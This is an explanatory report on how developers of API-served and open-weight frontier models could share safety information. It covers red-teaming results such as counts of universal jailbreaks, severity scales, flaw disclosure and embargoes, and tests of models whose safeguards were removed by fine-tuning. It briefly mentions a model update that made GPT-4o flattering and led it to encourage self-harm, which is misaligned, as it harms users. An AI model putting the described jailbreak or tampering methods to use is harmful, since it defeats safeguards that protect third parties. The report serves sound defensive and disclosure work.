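# Sharing safety information between developers of API-served and open-weight frontier AI models

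## How API-served and open-weight models differ for safety work

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. They write text and software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Some developers keep a model on servers and sell access to it over the internet, while others publish the model as files that anyone can download, run and alter. Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, sells access. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind Kimi, publishes its leading models, and several of the largest firms, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, do both.

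Developers of both kinds of model need safety information, meaning knowledge of how people attack and misuse models, which dangerous tasks a model can perform, and which safeguards work. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from giving harmful help, whether the developer trains it into the model or places it around the model. How a developer releases a model largely determines what the developer can observe and change afterwards, so each group learns things that the other doesn't know and could use.

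### Weights, APIs and open source

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion of them, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without asking permission. They can also change it, most simply by fine-tuning, which means training it a little further on new examples.

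The weights of an API-served model stay on servers that the developer controls or authorises. Users reach the model only through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Both categories include different degrees of access. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a scale that starts with models no outsider can use, followed by models available inside a single app, models open to other software through an API, and models that customers may fine-tune through the API without holding the weights. The more open levels are models with downloadable weights and, at the end of the scale, models whose developer publishes the weights, training data and code with no restriction on use.

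Only models at that far end are properly called "open source", though companies and journalists apply the term to anything downloadable. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, and none of them came with the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative, the body that maintains the standard definition, asks for. A Swiss public consortium has released a fully open national model, with its weights, data and training code. Most open-weight licences also carry conditions. Moonshot's, for instance, requires some businesses that sell access to Kimi K3 to sign a separate agreement. Such terms are a weak safeguard. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point to allegations that Chinese military users adopted Meta's models although the licence forbade it.

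Outside researchers who have a model's weights but not its training data and code can study what the model does and how it does it. They cannot retrain it from scratch, and they will struggle to trace a dangerous ability back to the training documents it came from.

### What a developer still controls after release

An API developer can search every request and response for signs of abuse, but it seldom sees what a user does next. Some hosts also choose to limit what they can see, so they may have no usage records to share. Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model* reports that Amazon runs its Ergo model on its own cloud service, Bedrock, without storing prompts or outputs or giving its operators access to them.

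The developer of an open-weight model does not see how people use copies on their own machines. Much of the use, however, goes through third-party hosts, companies that run other firms' models for paying customers. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one host, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) a day. That is about twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March 2026. Hosts may well have extensive records of how people use open-weight models, but they did not train those models, and no single host has all the records.

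An API developer can close a user's account, ask for proof of identity or restrict a model to chosen customers. A host of an open-weight model can do the same, but anyone it bans can download the weights and keep using the model. Filters, which screen a model's inputs and outputs, apply to every request to an API-served model, but they apply to a downloaded copy only if the person running it wants them to. The remaining safeguard is the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and people who hold the weights can often undo that training cheaply.

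When an API developer fixes a flaw in its model, every user gets the fixed version at once. An open-weight developer can publish a better version but, as Bengio and colleagues note, cannot guarantee that anyone will adopt it, and products built on the old version inherit its flaws.

The starkest difference is in whether a developer can withdraw a model after release. On 12 June 2026, the US government issued an export control order covering Anthropic's most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Commerce Department had learned of a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 model family and Work tool*, the jailbreak could get past Fable 5's safeguards and might let the model identify software vulnerabilities. The order barred foreign nationals from using the models, including Anthropic's own foreign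 staff, and the company chose to switch both off for everyone. The government lifted the restrictions within about a month, after Anthropic had added safeguards, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI launches most capable GPT model after delayed rollout* (2026). Fable 5 returned to general use, while Mythos 5 remained limited to some "trusted" US organisations.

Moonshot could not do this with Kimi K3. If a download site such as Hugging Face removes a model, casual users may give up, but determined ones will find a copy elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, says in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the loss of these controls is permanent. AISI also sees this permanence as a benefit of open weights, because a hospital or laboratory can build on a model knowing that its supplier will never alter it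 or take it away.

### What each side learns

Usage records give API developers a major advantage. They show which jailbreaks people try, what people ask the model for once a jailbreak works, and how they change tactics after a fix. Laboratory tests can't reproduce this information because testers have to guess what an attacker would do.

Developers of open-weight models learn more from outside researchers. Anyone can examine the internal workings of Kimi or DeepSeek, while people outside Anthropic can examine Claude's only on the company's terms. With the weights, outsiders can check a developer's claims, trace how a model represents a harmful request, and fine-tune it with the same public tools that an attacker would use. Some safety research is impossible without weights, including some of AISI's. Wider access makes it more likely that someone will find a serious flaw, but nobody is assigned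 to look, and a researcher who finds one is not required to tell the developer.

What developers learn from API-served models can help those who release open-weight models, and vice versa. In joint guidance, the model developer Z.AI and Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety, propose treating abuse of comparable API-served models as an indirect sign of what people do with downloaded ones (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*). Bengio and colleagues warn that attackers may use an open-weight model to find weaknesses that similar closed models share. API developers therefore have their own reasons to follow what researchers discover in other companies' open-weight models.

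### Who releases what

Amazon launched Ergo on 1 December 2026 and compared it with leading API-served and open-weight models in *Introducing Amazon Ergo* (Amazon, 2026). The table combines that list with other recent releases.

| Developer | Recent model | How people get it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | App and API only |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | App and API only; two gpt-oss models (August 2025) as open weights |
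| Google | Gemini | App and API only; the smaller Gemma models as open weights |
| Meta | Muse Spark | App and API; one version, Muse Spark Open (October 2026), as open weights |
| Amazon | Ergo | Open weights, and through Amazon's cloud |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open weights |
| Z.AI | GLM-5.3 | Open weights, after a stage of restricted access |
| DeepSeek | V4-Pro | Open weights |
| Mistral | Large 4 | Open weights |
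| Thinking Machines | Inkling | Open weights |
| Nvidia | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Open weights |

OpenAI, Google and Meta are mixed developers that each release some models as open weights and serve others only by API, so dividing companies into two camps is misleading. OpenAI can use what it learns from ChatGPT's users when it prepares an open-weight model, without any outside agreement or disclosure. Meta says in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that it gave the model additional safety training because its weights would be public. Moonshot or Z.AI would have to get comparable knowledge of misuse from their own, newer services or from a competitor.

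Companies also move between categories. OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2 in 2019 over fears of misuse, eventually released it, and then published no open-weight language model until gpt-oss. Thinking Machines' Inkling is open, but Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* cautions that the company may keep later models closed. A single model can also change category. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and scheduled the release of its weights for 27 July. For those eleven days, Moonshot had the controls of an API developer and a last chance to learn from the model's use before giving up most of those controls.

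### How far open-weight models lag

The best open-weight models trail the best API-served ones. Researchers usually measure the gap as the time between an open-weight model's release and the release of the earliest API-served model that performed as well.

The most careful public estimate of how far open-weight models lag in cyberattack skills comes from AISI, which put the gap at 4 to 7 months in July 2026. That is down from the 6 to 10 months it had measured internally for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The first of AISI's two methods was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, at four levels of difficulty, with five attempts at each task. On these tasks, GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a model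 five months older.

The second method used cyber ranges, simulated networks that the model must attack from start to finish on its own. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was released seven months before it and had not been the leading model. AISI gives the ranges less weight because it has few of them, and because a model may stall on a long task as easily because it plans poorly as because it lacks hacking skill. AISI also did not make a special effort to maximize the open-weight models' performance, so the true lag could be slightly shorter.

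That estimate is based on comparisons with closed models from February 2026 and earlier. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had recorded, and its figures do not show how long open-weight models will take to match them. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gives a partial answer. K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the most capable US models averaged 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. In earlier tests, only four publicly released closed models had completed it. On a separate exploit-writing test, K3 never gained full control of a target, whereas the strongest models did so in about 20 of 41 cases. The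 two institutes did not give the lag in months.

Measures of general ability give a similar range. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used an index that scores models from different years on a common scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026, and Amazon's Ergo, the strongest US open-weight model, was 175 days behind at its release. In September, Mozilla put the typical lag at about four months. The gap may widen. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Chinese developers face tighter limits on chips and on learning from US models' outputs, and projects a possible nine-month gap. It also cites the research group Epoch AI, which estimates that GLM-5.3 is already six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. The size of the gap evidently depends on the open-weight model and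 the task.

Even a nine-month lag between API-served and open-weight models is short enough to matter for sharing. If an API developer discovers that criminals are using a new model capability, open-weight developers will probably be preparing to release a model with a comparable capability within the year. The lower price of running open-weight models adds to the concern. AISI estimates that a full-length run on its cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and little more than a dollar with V4-Pro. The short lag also keeps findings about open-weight models relevant, since the model that outside researchers are studying today resembles the closed models of a few months ago, some of which are still in service.

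However, developers of API-served models have more time to act on safety information than developers of open-weight models. Anthropic can use a warning about Claude the day it arrives, as the June 2026 episode showed. Z.AI released GLM-5.2 four months after Opus 4.6 came out, so anything Anthropic had learned about the misuse of Opus 4.6 could have shaped GLM-5.2's tests and training only if it reached Z.AI within those four months. After that, the information could help only with Z.AI's next model.

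## Red-teaming findings and the reporting of flaws

A developer that receives a warning in time can do little with it unless its engineers can tell what went wrong and check whether their own model has the same flaw. Many such warnings come from red-teaming, in which people or programs act as attackers to find a model's flaws. Developers red-team their own models, hire outside testers, and receive reports from researchers they don't know. Some parts of a finding are more useful to another company than others, and some could do more harm if they leaked.

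### What a finding contains

Testers begin with a threat model, a set of assumptions about who the attacker is, what they want and what they can access. For an API-served model, the attacker is usually a customer who can only send requests and whose account the developer can close. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can also remove its filters and retrain it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) notes that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. A test in which no request got past the safeguards therefore gives an API developer some reassurance, but it covers only the weakest attacker an open-weight developer has to worry about.

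The test inputs are the harmful requests and the techniques testers use to get them answered. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a July press release from a non-profit that tests AI security, gives an example. FAR.AI's testers collected more than 60 publicly documented jailbreak techniques and wrote software to combine them. They ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four API-served models. The requests were about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives and cyberattacks.

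FAR.AI called an attack a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. By that standard, the testers found 448 universal jailbreaks for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5, 249 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Another developer can compare its own results with these counts only if it applies the same rule. It also needs to know what the testers treated as separate attacks, since all 448 jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 came from the same sixty-odd techniques.

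The choice of inputs matters as much as the rule. On Grok, the 1,000 random attacks produced 63 universal jailbreaks and the 500 expert-guided ones produced 385. A count of zero also does not show that a model is secure. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, mention a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. FAR.AI's search had found no universal jailbreaks on that model or on one other. Gleave runs FAR.AI, and Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, another AI safety non-profit.

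Severity is harder to standardise. After the government lifted its restrictions on Fable 5, Anthropic published a draft scale for jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks. It has four scores:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have
- how many kinds of target or attack it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could come across it

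The combined scores give a level from 0 to 4, and Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If the jailbreak gives an attacker nothing beyond existing tools, scoring stops at 0. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have been serious, but the same behaviour would score 0 today because every scanner detects it.

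Open-weight releases also change the baseline for judging how severe a jailbreak is. Once anyone can download a model that finds a certain class of software flaw, a jailbreak that makes Claude find the same class adds little to what attackers can do. A severity rating therefore needs a date, and API developers need up-to-date knowledge of open-weight models to rate flaws in their own models.

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry non-profit, has since proposed a scale that it hopes all developers will use. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, this scale also has four scores, each from zero to three, and gives most weight to what the attacker gains. The FMF is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the scale before then. For now, a developer that receives a capability score of 3 needs to know which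 scale was used, because the maximum is 3 on the FMF's scale and 4 on Anthropic's.

A model can respond differently to the same prompt, so a finding should also state how often the attack worked and under what conditions. OpenAI, for instance, accepts reports of hijacked AI agents only if the behaviour occurs at least half of the time (Help Net Security, *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward*, 2026). Developers told Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (*FLARE-AI*, 2026) that they need to know the model's version, how the tester reached it and, because local laws differ, where the tester was. Most reporting forms ask only for the model's name, but "Claude" could mean any of several models, in different modes, on Anthropic's website or inside another company's product.

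Red-teaming findings are easier to confirm for open-weight models because a downloaded file does not change, so another laboratory can repeat a test on exactly the same model years later. An API developer may update a model without its users noticing, and nobody outside the company can then confirm the original result.

The final part of a finding is the list of models affected. This list is much more useful if the testers also name the models on which the attack failed, because other developers can then look for what differs between the two groups.

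### Which parts carry over

Harmful test requests and grading rules are the easiest parts of a red-teaming finding for another developer to reuse. Z.AI could put FAR.AI's requests to its own model, apply the three-quarters rule and get a comparable result, whatever safeguards it uses. The attack itself may not work on another model, but CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* (24 September 2026) reports that some attacks researchers found on small open-weight models have also worked on API-served frontier models. An attack that defeats a model's trained refusals probably has a better chance of working elsewhere than one that evades a particular company's filter, because developers train both open-weight and API-served models to refuse.

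The usefulness of a finding about filters depends heavily on the company. Anthropic trains its cyber filters to sort requests into four categories, from prohibited to benign. For Fable 5, it set them to block many harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. Anthropic can use a report of a request that got past the filters to find where they are weak. Moonshot could not use that report to repair downloaded copies of Kimi K3, which may have no filter. It could still use Anthropic's published list of what belongs in each category as a starting point for its own tests.

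The dispute that led to the June 2026 shutdown of Fable 5 shows how much can depend on whether a finding also applies to other models. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), the jailbreak came from a report by Amazon. Anthropic officials told the government that it was fairly simple, that other models could do the same, and that it revealed no flaw in Fable 5's safety systems. Katie Moussouris, a security executive with whom Anthropic had shared the report, also thought the government had overreacted. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this view, and the government evidently took the finding more seriously. But they disagreed largely about how Fable 5 compared with other models, so a comparison that included open-weight models could have helped settle the dispute. If Anthropic was right, the developers of those other models needed the report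 as well.

FAR.AI's results give developers another reason to share findings. Finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, whereas $14,200 of searching found none on the other two models. An attacker whom one model refuses can try a weaker one. FAR.AI used only public techniques that some developers had already learned to block, so part of the gap seems to exist because defensive knowledge has not spread.

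### What pooling adds

When two companies compare their lists of flaws, each learns about some it missed. They can also estimate how many flaws neither has found. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count animals they cannot see all at once.

Suppose, as an illustration, that two teams test the same model. Team A finds 40 flaws, Team B finds 30, and 20 flaws are on both lists. Team A has therefore found 20 of Team B's 30 flaws, or two thirds. If Team B's list is a fair sample of all the flaws in the model, Team A has found about two thirds of them too, and as it found 40, there must be about 60. The general formula multiplies the two counts and divides by the overlap:

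40 × 30 / 20 = 60

Together the teams have found 50 different flaws (40 + 30 − 20), so about 10 remain unseen. Neither team could have estimated the number of unseen flaws from its own list alone.

The calculation assumes that the two searches are independent, so a flaw on Team A's list is no more likely than any other to be on Team B's. This is often untrue of red teams, because they read the same papers and try the same public techniques first. They then find the same easy flaws, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. If the model had 100 flaws, independent teams that found 40 and 30 would share about 12 on average. If similar methods raised the overlap to 20, the formula would give a total of 60, and the teams would believe that 10 flaws remained when the true number was 50.

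Specialisation has the opposite effect. If one team looks mainly for biological misuse and the other for cyber misuse, or if one has only the API and the other has the weights, their lists may hardly overlap and the estimate will be too high. The estimate is also unreliable if the developer fixes some flaws between the two searches. The teams must also agree on what counts as the same flaw, which is difficult when testers can produce hundreds of jailbreaks by recombining a few dozen techniques.

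Even so, a rough estimate of the remaining flaws is better than none, as long as teams with similar methods treat it as a minimum. To make one, they would need descriptions precise enough to tell when two teams have found the same flaw, but not the working attacks. Open-weight models are also the easiest to try this method on, because any company can test the same file without asking the developer for access.

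### From discovery to publication

Software companies have long used coordinated vulnerability disclosure to handle flaws that outsiders find. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) describes it as a process in which the finder tells the vendor first and the public learns of the flaw only after the vendor has had enough time to deal with it. When a flaw affects several vendors, an intermediary such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can help. The center has taken in reports, arranged fixes across companies and published advisories since 1988.

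A researcher who finds a problem in an AI model must first decide whether it is worth reporting. Longpre and colleagues define a flaw broadly, as any set of conditions or behaviours that allows a violation of a written or implied policy about an AI system's safety, security or other undesirable effects. This includes jailbreaks that nobody has misused and failures that have already hurt someone. Longpre's earlier paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), helped shape the definition.

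The researcher then writes a flaw report. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems and found that the forms ranged from 7 fields to 53. A long form gives the developer more information, but fewer people will complete it. Their own form, FLARE-AI, requires six answers and allows up to about 30. The first questions are whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the form ends and refers the researcher to the appropriate authorities, because merely possessing or sending the evidence can be a crime. Otherwise, the answers about harm and bad intentions determine which further questions appear.

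A flaw report has to reach everyone who could act on it, but the researcher must usually fill in a separate form for each company. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. FLARE-AI, released in July 2026, produces a machine-readable report and suggests recipients based on the model named in it, and the researcher chooses which of them will get it. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes a similar system based on subscriptions, in which Meta, for example, would receive every report tagged "Llama 3.3". Companies that host open-weight models could subscribe to reports on the models they serve, so reports would also reach firms that neither trained nor released a model but can put a filter in front of it.

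FLARE-AI's reach among open-weight developers is uncertain. The team consulted 49 experts, including nine from AI developers, but none from Moonshot, Z.AI, DeepSeek or Mistral. Anyone with an email address for these companies can send them a report, but the companies may not read it, reproduce the flaw or reply.

Developers that receive a report are supposed to reproduce the flaw, judge its severity and tell the researcher what they will do. This process often fails for jailbreaks. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities, though only 8% of the companies that build models lacked one. Of the 11 vendors whose policies mentioned jailbreaks, only three accepted reports of them. Google argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and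 that a complete fix may be infeasible. These are reasonable grounds for excluding jailbreaks from a programme that pays for conventional security bugs, but much weaker grounds for having no adequate channel for reporting them, since the danger from a jailbreak is usually to people other than the user.

The situation has improved only in places. OpenAI opened a public programme for safety flaws in March 2026 but excluded jailbreaks, apart from occasional private campaigns on subjects such as biological risk. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI also exclude jailbreaks. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model would give instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that some companies fear lawsuits, because a record of a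 known risk could help a plaintiff prove negligence, but they offer no direct evidence that this explains any particular company's silence.

Once a developer has accepted a report, the two sides would normally agree on an embargo, during which the developer works on a fix and the researcher does not publish. Under the older software norms, this lasted a few months and the researcher could still warn other affected companies in private. The private jailbreak programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic are stricter. Participants sign non-disclosure agreements with no end date, and Anthropic's covers even jailbreaks that the company has already fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say it is unclear whether a participant may tell a second developer about a jailbreak that affects both. A researcher who reported a flaw in Claude through Anthropic's programme might not be free to warn Moonshot that Kimi has it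 too.

Anthropic has shown that a developer can run a more open channel. Its programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, set up after the June shutdown, accepts reports from anyone without a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and they are free to tell other vendors. The programme pays nothing and covers only cyber jailbreaks. Anthropic was also setting up a team to watch its reporting channels around the clock, according to The Decoder. Its biological and chemical programme may be stricter partly because the danger is greater, since a leaked weapon recipe cannot be patched. That is a reason to keep harmful content secret, but that programme's non-disclosure agreement also covers the existence of the flaw.

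### Legal protection for testers

Testing a model for harmful outputs usually breaks the provider's terms of use, so a researcher who reports a jailbreak may be admitting to a violation. A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who test in good faith. Piao and colleagues found safe harbours in 67% of the policies that mention AI and in only 18% of the others. Some of these safe harbours protect conventional security research and may not cover jailbreaks, especially where the company has put jailbreaks out of scope.

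HackerOne, which runs reporting programmes for many companies, introduced a standard safe harbour for AI testing in January 2026. According to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* (2026), a company that adopts it promises to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, take no legal action over it, grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms, and support the researcher if a third party makes a claim. These promises apply only to systems that the company owns or controls.

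That limit matters for flaws that affect several models. Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak in one company's model and wants to know whether it works on five others. The researcher needs each company's permission to test its service, and one refusal leaves a gap in the list of affected models. With an open-weight model, the researcher can run a private copy without an account that a provider might suspend. The licence still applies, and no developer can waive laws against possessing certain material.

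Longpre and colleagues consider safe harbours essential, and on this evidence they are right. But legal protection for a test is much less useful if the researcher must keep the result secret from other companies whose models have the same flaw. For cross-company sharing, researchers need both a safe harbour and permission to notify other affected developers.

### The unequal fix

The steps before a fix can work equally well for both kinds of model, but they differ once the developer has one. In April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that made the model excessively flattering and led it to encourage self-harm, then reverted to an earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, whose release OpenAI could not have reversed and which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

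Suppose an API-served model and an open-weight model each have one million users, and a flaw in both becomes known on the same day. Exposure can be measured in user-days, where one user-day is one person using the flawed version for one day. The API developer installs a fix after 3 days, so its users accumulate 3 million user-days. The open-weight developer publishes corrected weights after 10 days, so its users accumulate 10 million before a fix is available. Half of them then switch immediately. The other 500,000 keep the old weights for the remaining 80 days of a 90-day period, which adds 40 million user-days and brings the total to 50 million.

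| Illustration: one million users over 90 days | Exposure in user-days |
|---|---|
| API-served model, fix on day 3 | 3 million |
| Open-weight model, corrected weights on day 10, all users switch | 10 million |
| Same, nine in ten switch | 18 million |
| Same, half switch | 50 million |
| Same, nobody switches | 90 million |

These numbers are all assumptions, including the share of users who switch. With these assumptions, a faster fix would help the open-weight developer very little. If it published corrected weights on day 3 and half of its users switched, the total would still be 46.5 million. Getting more users to switch would help far more, and hosts are the obvious place to start, because a host that installs the new weights protects all its customers at once.

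User-days are a sensible measure for flaws that harm the person using the model, such as one that lets a malicious web page take over an AI agent. Most people want protection from such flaws and will update if they hear about them. User-days are a poor measure for jailbreaks, because someone who wants help with a weapon will never install a version that refuses. That person can keep the old file indefinitely, so deliberate misusers would lose nothing even if every honest user switched on the first day.

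An API developer can act against misusers directly, even before it has a fix. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company kept Fable 5 switched off from 12 June to 1 July. During that time, nobody could use the jailbreak unless they had some other access to the model, but honest users lost access too.

An API developer can use a jailbreak report to fix the vulnerability. An open-weight developer can do little about the copies already in circulation, so the report is mainly useful for its next model and for hosts that run the current one behind filters.

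### Early sharing, late publication and redaction

Attack reports are an information hazard, meaning that true information in them could do harm if it spread. The working prompt in a report is dangerous only while some model remains vulnerable to it, but any output the report includes, such as a method for making a toxin, stays dangerous after every developer has fixed its model. Other companies rarely need to see that output. Developers and researchers can limit the harm by controlling who gets a report, when they publish it and what they leave out.

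The case for sharing findings early and privately is strongest when an open-weight release is close. Until the weights are published, the developer can still retrain the model, repeat its tests or delay the release, and every copy will include any improvement. Moonshot had an opportunity like this in the eleven days between offering Kimi K3 as a service and releasing its weights. A report that arrived after that would have been much less useful, however complete. It therefore makes sense to send a preliminary warning before the testers have finished grading the flaw or checking every model.

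Every additional recipient of a flaw report could leak or misuse it, and a competitor might use it to embarrass the company whose model failed. Preliminary findings are more often wrong, and a developer that receives many false alarms will stop reading the reports. The Frontier Model Forum's private sharing agreement addresses some of these concerns, but only among its members. For developers outside such an agreement, a sensible first message would name the type of flaw, the models affected and the likely severity, and offer to send the full attack to a named security contact.

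Delayed publication suits API-served models well. In the illustration, a researcher who waits 90 days publishes 87 days after the API developer has fixed the flaw, when the prompt no longer works on that developer's model. But half a million people are still using the flawed version of the open-weight model on day 90. Waiting another 90 days would help only if more of them switched, and it would keep other developers uninformed unless they had received the report privately. If the flaw affects both kinds of model, there may be no safe date to publish the complete attack.

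Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, the testing organisation Transluce gives developers early warning of a flaw if it is reproducible and widely agreed to be undesirable, if attackers could soon do real harm with it, and if a specific, feasible technical fix exists. The policy includes universal jailbreaks and handles most problems with a model's behaviour separately. The requirement for a fix suits released open-weight models poorly, because corrected weights may exist without reaching the people who matter most. Read strictly, it would deny an embargo to some of the flaws whose publication could do the most lasting damage. It would be better to ask whether advance notice lets anyone reduce the harm, such as a host or the developer of a forthcoming model.

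When no fix can reach every copy of a model, the remaining safeguard is to redact what is published about the flaw. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that researchers keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential but be free to describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay. The FMF already has experts review its cyber publications for information hazards, according to Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Cyber Workstream*. Anthropic's severity scale includes a score for how easily attackers could discover a jailbreak, which is lowest when a trusted reporter keeps the jailbreak confidential and highest when it is already public. Publishing the complete attack can therefore make a flaw more severe, and no later correction will undo that for weights already in circulation.

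Redaction also has drawbacks. Outsiders cannot check a claim if they cannot repeat the test, and a company could hide an embarrassing failure by calling the details hazardous. A general description may also be enough for a skilled attacker to reconstruct the method but not for a small developer to test for it. Writing two versions of the report would reduce these problems. The public version would state the models and versions tested, the grading rule, the success rate, the severity and whether a fix exists. The full version, still without the harmful outputs, would go to developers preparing a release, hosts that can add a filter, and an independent tester who can confirm the result. A developer can have a good claim to the full version without belonging to any particular group, but it should be able to name the person who will receive it and say what that person can still change.

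## Evaluations of dangerous capability and misuse

A jailbreak report shows that someone got past a safeguard. The potential harm depends on what the model can do without that safeguard. Developers measure this with dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, break into a network or do damage on a similar scale. The tests are expensive and need specialists, so developers have good reason to share the work. But API-served and open-weight models need different tests, and a result for one kind often has to be reinterpreted somewhat before it is useful for the other.

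### Testing a service and testing a file

Tse and colleagues accept that the developer of an API-served model can test the system customers will use, with refusals, filters and monitoring switched on. For an open-weight model, they want the developer to estimate what a well-resourced actor could make the model do by fine-tuning it. A test of what a model can do after a capable adversary has modified it is called a worst-case evaluation. They also argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of measured capability than an API-served model, because its score on release understates what people can make it do.

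The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a test by the non-profit SaferAI. Z.AI's GLM-5.2 refused none of the cyberattack or dual-use biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark. Those refusals are relevant to deciding whether the public should have API access to Opus 4.7, but they don't show what the model could do for someone who got around them. Z.AI could use that information because its own models may reach the same level within months. Measuring those capabilities requires a "helpful-only" version of Opus 4.7, one that does not refuse, and only Anthropic can make one or lend it to a tester.

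Tampering tests are also useful to API developers, because someone may steal a model's weights or a future jailbreak may expose abilities that refusals now hide. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) suggest tampering with important models before deployment to assess their risks. They found that even defences built to withstand tampering are easy to undo. They also released 64 models for studying whether training has removed an ability or only suppressed it.

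Open-weight developers have published little evidence of such testing. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed disclosures from three of them as of July 2025. Meta had reported testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats without giving its methods or results. Alibaba had published a short test of refusals for its Qwen models, and DeepSeek had published no safety evaluations. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposed evaluation approaches suited to the particular risks of open weights, and checked for four of them in 37 families of open-weight models released from 2025 through April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

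Lack of time may be part of the reason. In August 2026, Z.AI held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A company can run existing tests in two weeks, but it can hardly write new biology questions, recruit experts to answer them for comparison and run a trial with volunteers in that time.

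### The safety gap

The safety gap is how much more dangerous capability a model has with its safeguards removed than with them intact. Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR.AI would ideally measure it with realistic harmful requests and expert answers, but they knew of no such benchmark, and publishing one could help an attacker. They instead estimate dangerous capability by multiplying accuracy, the share of multiple-choice questions about related but harmless knowledge that the model answers correctly, by compliance, the share of openly harmful requests it complies with.

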